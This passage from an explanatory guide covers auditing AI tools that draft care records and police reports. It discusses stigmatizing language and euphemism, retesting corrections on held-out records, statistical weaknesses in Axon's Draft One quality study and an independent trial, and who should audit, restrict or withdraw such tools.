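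Even a careful check may come too late to protect the editor's own memory. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* that errors in an AI report can distort how people remember and perceive an incident. Reviewing the report for errors and watching the body-camera footage each gave partial protection. The 432 participants had first read an accurate summary of the incident, according to the journal version, *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (2026).

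An editor can guard against this by writing down the main facts before opening the draft. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, recommends something similar for police in Just Science's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026). Officers would start with their own outline or dictated notes, let the software turn them into prose, then review every sentence.

Software can also flag suspect phrases and suggest replacements. *Identifying and Reducing Stigmatizing Language in Home Health Care* (Zhang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes plans for ENGAGE, a system that would do this for home health care nurses. Reviewers, including nurses and a patient, will rate whether each suggestion removes the stigma and keeps the meaning. The team expects to have a design ready for a clinical trial in April 2027, so nobody knows yet how nurses will respond to the flags. A nurse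 who keeps getting flagged might delete an awkward fact instead of rewording it, which would reduce the number of flagged phrases but make the record worse.

### Rewriting the source before the model uses it

An organization can remove slanted language from old notes before a model reads them. Huang and colleagues tried this with the most affected model for each of their four medical conditions. They told the model to rewrite the note without blame, doubt or disparagement, keeping every clinically relevant fact and adding nothing. The model then chose a treatment from its rewritten note. For comparison, they also let it reason at length about the original note.

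Reasoning helped only partly, and it helped less as the number of slanted phrases grew. For the cirrhosis patient, it barely helped in the most slanted notes. Having the model rewrite the note first worked less well than reasoning.

The researchers conclude that models struggle to recognize stigmatizing language. They may be right, but part of the shortfall could come from the facts in the notes. The stigmatizing sickle cell note reports heavier oxycodone use than the neutral one, and a rewrite that keeps every fact must keep that difference, so even a flawless rewrite might not have restored the model's original choice. Counting the stigmatizing phrases left in the rewritten notes would help show how much of the failure came from the model.

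Huang's team had each model clean its own input because the team considers it largely impractical for real hospitals to run a second model only as a filter. A council that summarizes files overnight might find a second model practical enough to test. The rewritten copy should go only to the model, and the original should stay in the file as evidence.

### Training and open notes

Training is the least direct remedy, since it works only if people remember it while writing or reading. *When Words Shape Care* reports on a one-hour workshop for 69 first-year medical students. Afterward, the students were better at spotting biased wording, such as "claims" and labels that define patients by their illness. Attendance was voluntary, and the study didn't test whether the students' own notes changed. People may also recognize a slant and still be influenced by it, as the sickle cell experiment suggested.

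Some before-and-after evidence from live records suggests that notes change when patients can read them. *Changes in Documentation After Implementing Open Notes in Mental Health Care* compared 876 notes on 97 patients and found changes in 11 of 16 features of the language. For example, the rating for how easy the notes were to understand rose from 2.47 to 2.73 on a three-point scale. The study apparently had no comparison group, so something else may have caused the changes. When a model drafts the notes, letting patients read them won't change how the model writes, but it might change how a person edits the draft.

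### When kinder wording hides a need

Neutral wording protects a person's credibility, but a euphemism can remove facts as well as insulting language. Researchers quoted by EHRIntelligence warn that physicians may find it hard to document care accurately without words such as "nonadherence." An editor can tell a neutral correction from a euphemism by checking whether the new wording keeps every fact the decision needs.

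Mrs. Hale's signed record contains the sentence "She refuses to bathe." In the recording, she said, "I won't have a bath on my own now. I'm scared of slipping." A manager deciding on home care needs to know that she won't bathe alone and why.

| Version | Won't bathe alone | Afraid of slipping | Blames her |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Signed record:** "She refuses to bathe." | Distorted | Missing | Yes |
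| **Bad correction:** "She has her own routine for bathing." | Missing | Missing | No |
| **Good correction:** "She will not bathe alone because she is afraid of slipping." | Stated | Stated | No |

The bad correction would pass a search for stigmatizing words, but it could leave her with less help than the original would, because the original at least shows that she isn't bathing. The good correction requires the recording, because a program that is given only "She refuses to bathe" and isn't allowed to add anything can't restore her reason for not bathing.

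Euphemism can hide danger as well as need. Zhang's team found a phrase in home nurses' notes about a patient who "claims smoking cessation, but ashtray still noted on nightstand." Changing this to "is working toward quitting" would remove the suspicion, but also the mention of the ashtray. If the patient uses oxygen at home, the next nurse needs to know about the ashtray because a cigarette can start a fire. The note could instead say, "He says he has stopped smoking. There was an ashtray on his nightstand." This gives both facts and lets the reader ask him about it.

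Which facts a record should keep depends on the decision it will inform. In Huang's stigmatizing sickle cell note, the patient "has been cussing at nurse," and the neutral version leaves this out. Leaving it out makes sense when a doctor is choosing his pain relief. But a manager deciding whether to send a nurse alone to his home might need to know about it, and should also know that he was in severe pain at the time.

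### Retesting after a correction

A correction that does nothing can still look successful when it is tested on the records that exposed the fault. Suppose a tool mentions a documented fall in 80 percent of its drafts of each record. The auditor collects the drafts that left it out, changes the prompt and runs those records again. About 80 percent of the new drafts will mention the fall, even if the new prompt has no effect.

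The retest therefore needs held-out records, which nobody looked at while working on the correction. If someone uses the results to adjust the prompt again, those records are no longer a fresh test, so the auditor should keep several batches in reserve.

Both the old and new versions of the tool should summarize the held-out pairs, in random order. The auditor then applies the same measures and margins as before, because a change of measure could make the gap seem to shrink. A smaller gap isn't enough by itself, as two invented corrections show. They start from the tool that mentioned an inability to cope in 20 more of the men's summaries than the women's:

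| Summaries that mention it, out of 600 | Men | Women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 226 | 206 | 20 |
| After correction A | 227 | 225 | 2 |
| After correction B | 207 | 205 | 2 |

Correction A restores the fact to women's summaries. Correction B mostly removes it from men's summaries, so the tool treats men and women more equally but becomes less useful.

The auditor also has to rerun the pairs for every other group in the plan. A prompt that asks for every difficulty might help older women but make people with a history of addiction sound more dangerous. It could also lead the model to invent difficulties, so the retest should count statements that the source doesn't support.

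The council should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model or anyone changes the prompt, template, settings or speech recognition. A smaller monthly test can catch unannounced changes.

### Axon's quality study

Other people can rely on an audit only if its report lets them check the work. Axon's main quality study of Draft One, *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives*, is more open than many suppliers' claims but leaves important questions unanswered. It describes a double-blind comparison of 59 police reports that officers wrote alone with 59 that they edited from Draft One's drafts. Twenty-four outside experts in policing, criminal law and equity rated the reports from 1 to 5 without knowing which were which, and each report got two ratings.

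| Average rating | Officers alone | Draft One, edited | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.73 | 3.83 | Not given |
| Neutrality | 4.12 | 4.13 | Not given |
| Objectivity | 4.11 | 4.12 | Not given |
| Terminology | 3.97 | 4.20 | 0.033 |
| Coherence | 3.75 | 4.05 | 0.019 |

Axon concludes that the Draft One reports were significantly better on terminology and coherence and about as good on the other three scales. But Holm's correction for testing five scales requires the smallest p-value to be 0.01 or less, so neither improvement remains statistically significant.

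The company also counted "very active" words about suspects, such as "run," and found significantly fewer in the Draft One reports. It suggests that this may better support the presumption of innocence, but the drafts may instead have made suspects' actions sound milder than they were. An auditor can't tell which from the word count without checking the footage.

Axon deserves credit for using outside raters, stating a margin (0.25 points), publishing the counts behind the ratings and explaining why it excluded two reports. The main weakness is how it chose the reports. They came from customers who had agreed to share data, and Axon doesn't describe assigning officers to the tool at random, so better writers may have been more likely to use it. The sample sizes also don't match. The counts show 118 ratings for each group, but the averages are labeled 113, and the word comparison lists 66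 and 49. The study didn't compare suspects or victims from different groups, so its neutrality scores aren't evidence about bias between those groups.

Adams and colleagues ran an independent test in which 92 police supervisors gave 354 ratings to 80 reports from a randomized trial. The supervisors couldn't tell which reports had involved AI. They saw no overall difference in quality, but rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate (p = 0.038) and less complete. They approved about 22 percent of the reports in each group. The ACLU uses these results to argue that the technology's benefits may be illusory, and quotes Adams's statement that no independent evaluation supports the vendors' claims.

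Random assignment makes this the stronger design, but the accuracy result has the same weakness as Axon's. Accuracy was one of six ratings, and with six comparisons Holm's correction requires the smallest p-value to be below about 0.008. After correcting for the number of comparisons, neither study shows a clear difference in quality. Both also measured how good the reports seemed to readers and did not check them against the footage.

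### What an audit report should state

With the following details, a reader could find most of these problems and repeat the test:

- the tool, the model version, the dates, the settings and the full prompt and template
- the decision, the groups, the harmful direction, the measures and the margins, with a note of anything that changed after the results came in
- who chose the records, how many there were at the start, and why any dropped out
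- the counts for every measure and group, including those that showed no difference, with confidence intervals and the noise floor
- how often the raters agreed, and the worst pairs of summaries beside their sources
- who paid for the audit, who carried it out, and whether anyone could block publication

Real care records usually have to stay private, but the auditor can publish the code and a set of pairs of invented records, as Rickman did. Prompts should be easier to release, but according to Open Rights Group, the Home Office refused a request for the prompts used for its asylum summaries, so outsiders can't tell what the department told the model to include. If an organization has a good reason to keep a prompt secret, it can still show it to an independent auditor.

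### Who should do the audit

A supplier can test each version before release and fix what it finds, but it profits when the tests find no problems. A buyer holds the live records and knows how it makes its decisions, but it may be reluctant to criticize a tool it has just paid for, and it may lack the skills to test it. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* reports that about three-quarters of US law enforcement agencies have fewer than 25 officers and that most have no AI experts.

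Buyers also can't rely on what their staff tell them about a tool. Adams told Just Science about a randomized trial in which Draft One saved officers no time, although about half of those who used it believed it had. If people can misjudge something as familiar as how long a report takes, their impression that a tool treats everyone fairly is weak evidence that it does.

Regulators can demand evidence that others can't get, but they often act only after something has gone wrong. Outside researchers have less reason to protect the product and usually want to publish, but they depend on someone else for access. Rickman could run the London audit because a council's records were available for research.

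It is probably best for the supplier to test every version, for an outside group to keep test records that the supplier has never seen, and for the buyer to check drafts from its own cases. A regulator should be able to inspect all of this work. For the asylum tools, Alsherif and Deen want an independent investigation by the borders inspectorate and an entry in the government's public register of algorithms.

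### Deploying, restricting or withdrawing a tool

A tool is ready for general use if it meets the agreed margin on every fact the decision depends on, for every group in the plan, and the organization keeps the evidence needed to investigate a complaint. An inconclusive result isn't a pass, but it can justify a limited trial in which a computer chooses at random which cases get the tool. Going back to notes written entirely by people won't necessarily be fairer, since Zhou and colleagues found that clinicians' edits added more listed terms than they removed.

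If the tool fails only on some kinds of record, the organization can block its use for those. A tool that softens accounts of violence may be fine for staff meeting minutes but shouldn't draft child protection reports. People who receive the records can also set limits. Criminal Legal News reports that after Draft One placed an officer at a scene where the officer had not been, prosecutors in King County, Washington, announced in September 2024 that they would not accept police narratives produced with AI.

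An organization should withdraw a tool if a serious fault remains after correction, if it can't identify the records the tool helped to write, or if the supplier keeps changing the model without notice. It therefore needs a way to carry on without the tool. Norris reports that in the asylum pilot, cases whose summaries failed the specialists' check went ahead in the usual way. A council that has already cut the hours its social workers spend on records may no longer have that option.

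Switching off the tool doesn't correct the records it has already helped to write. The council has to find those records, restore the missing facts where the sources still exist, and reconsider the decisions based on those records, starting with cases where it refused help.
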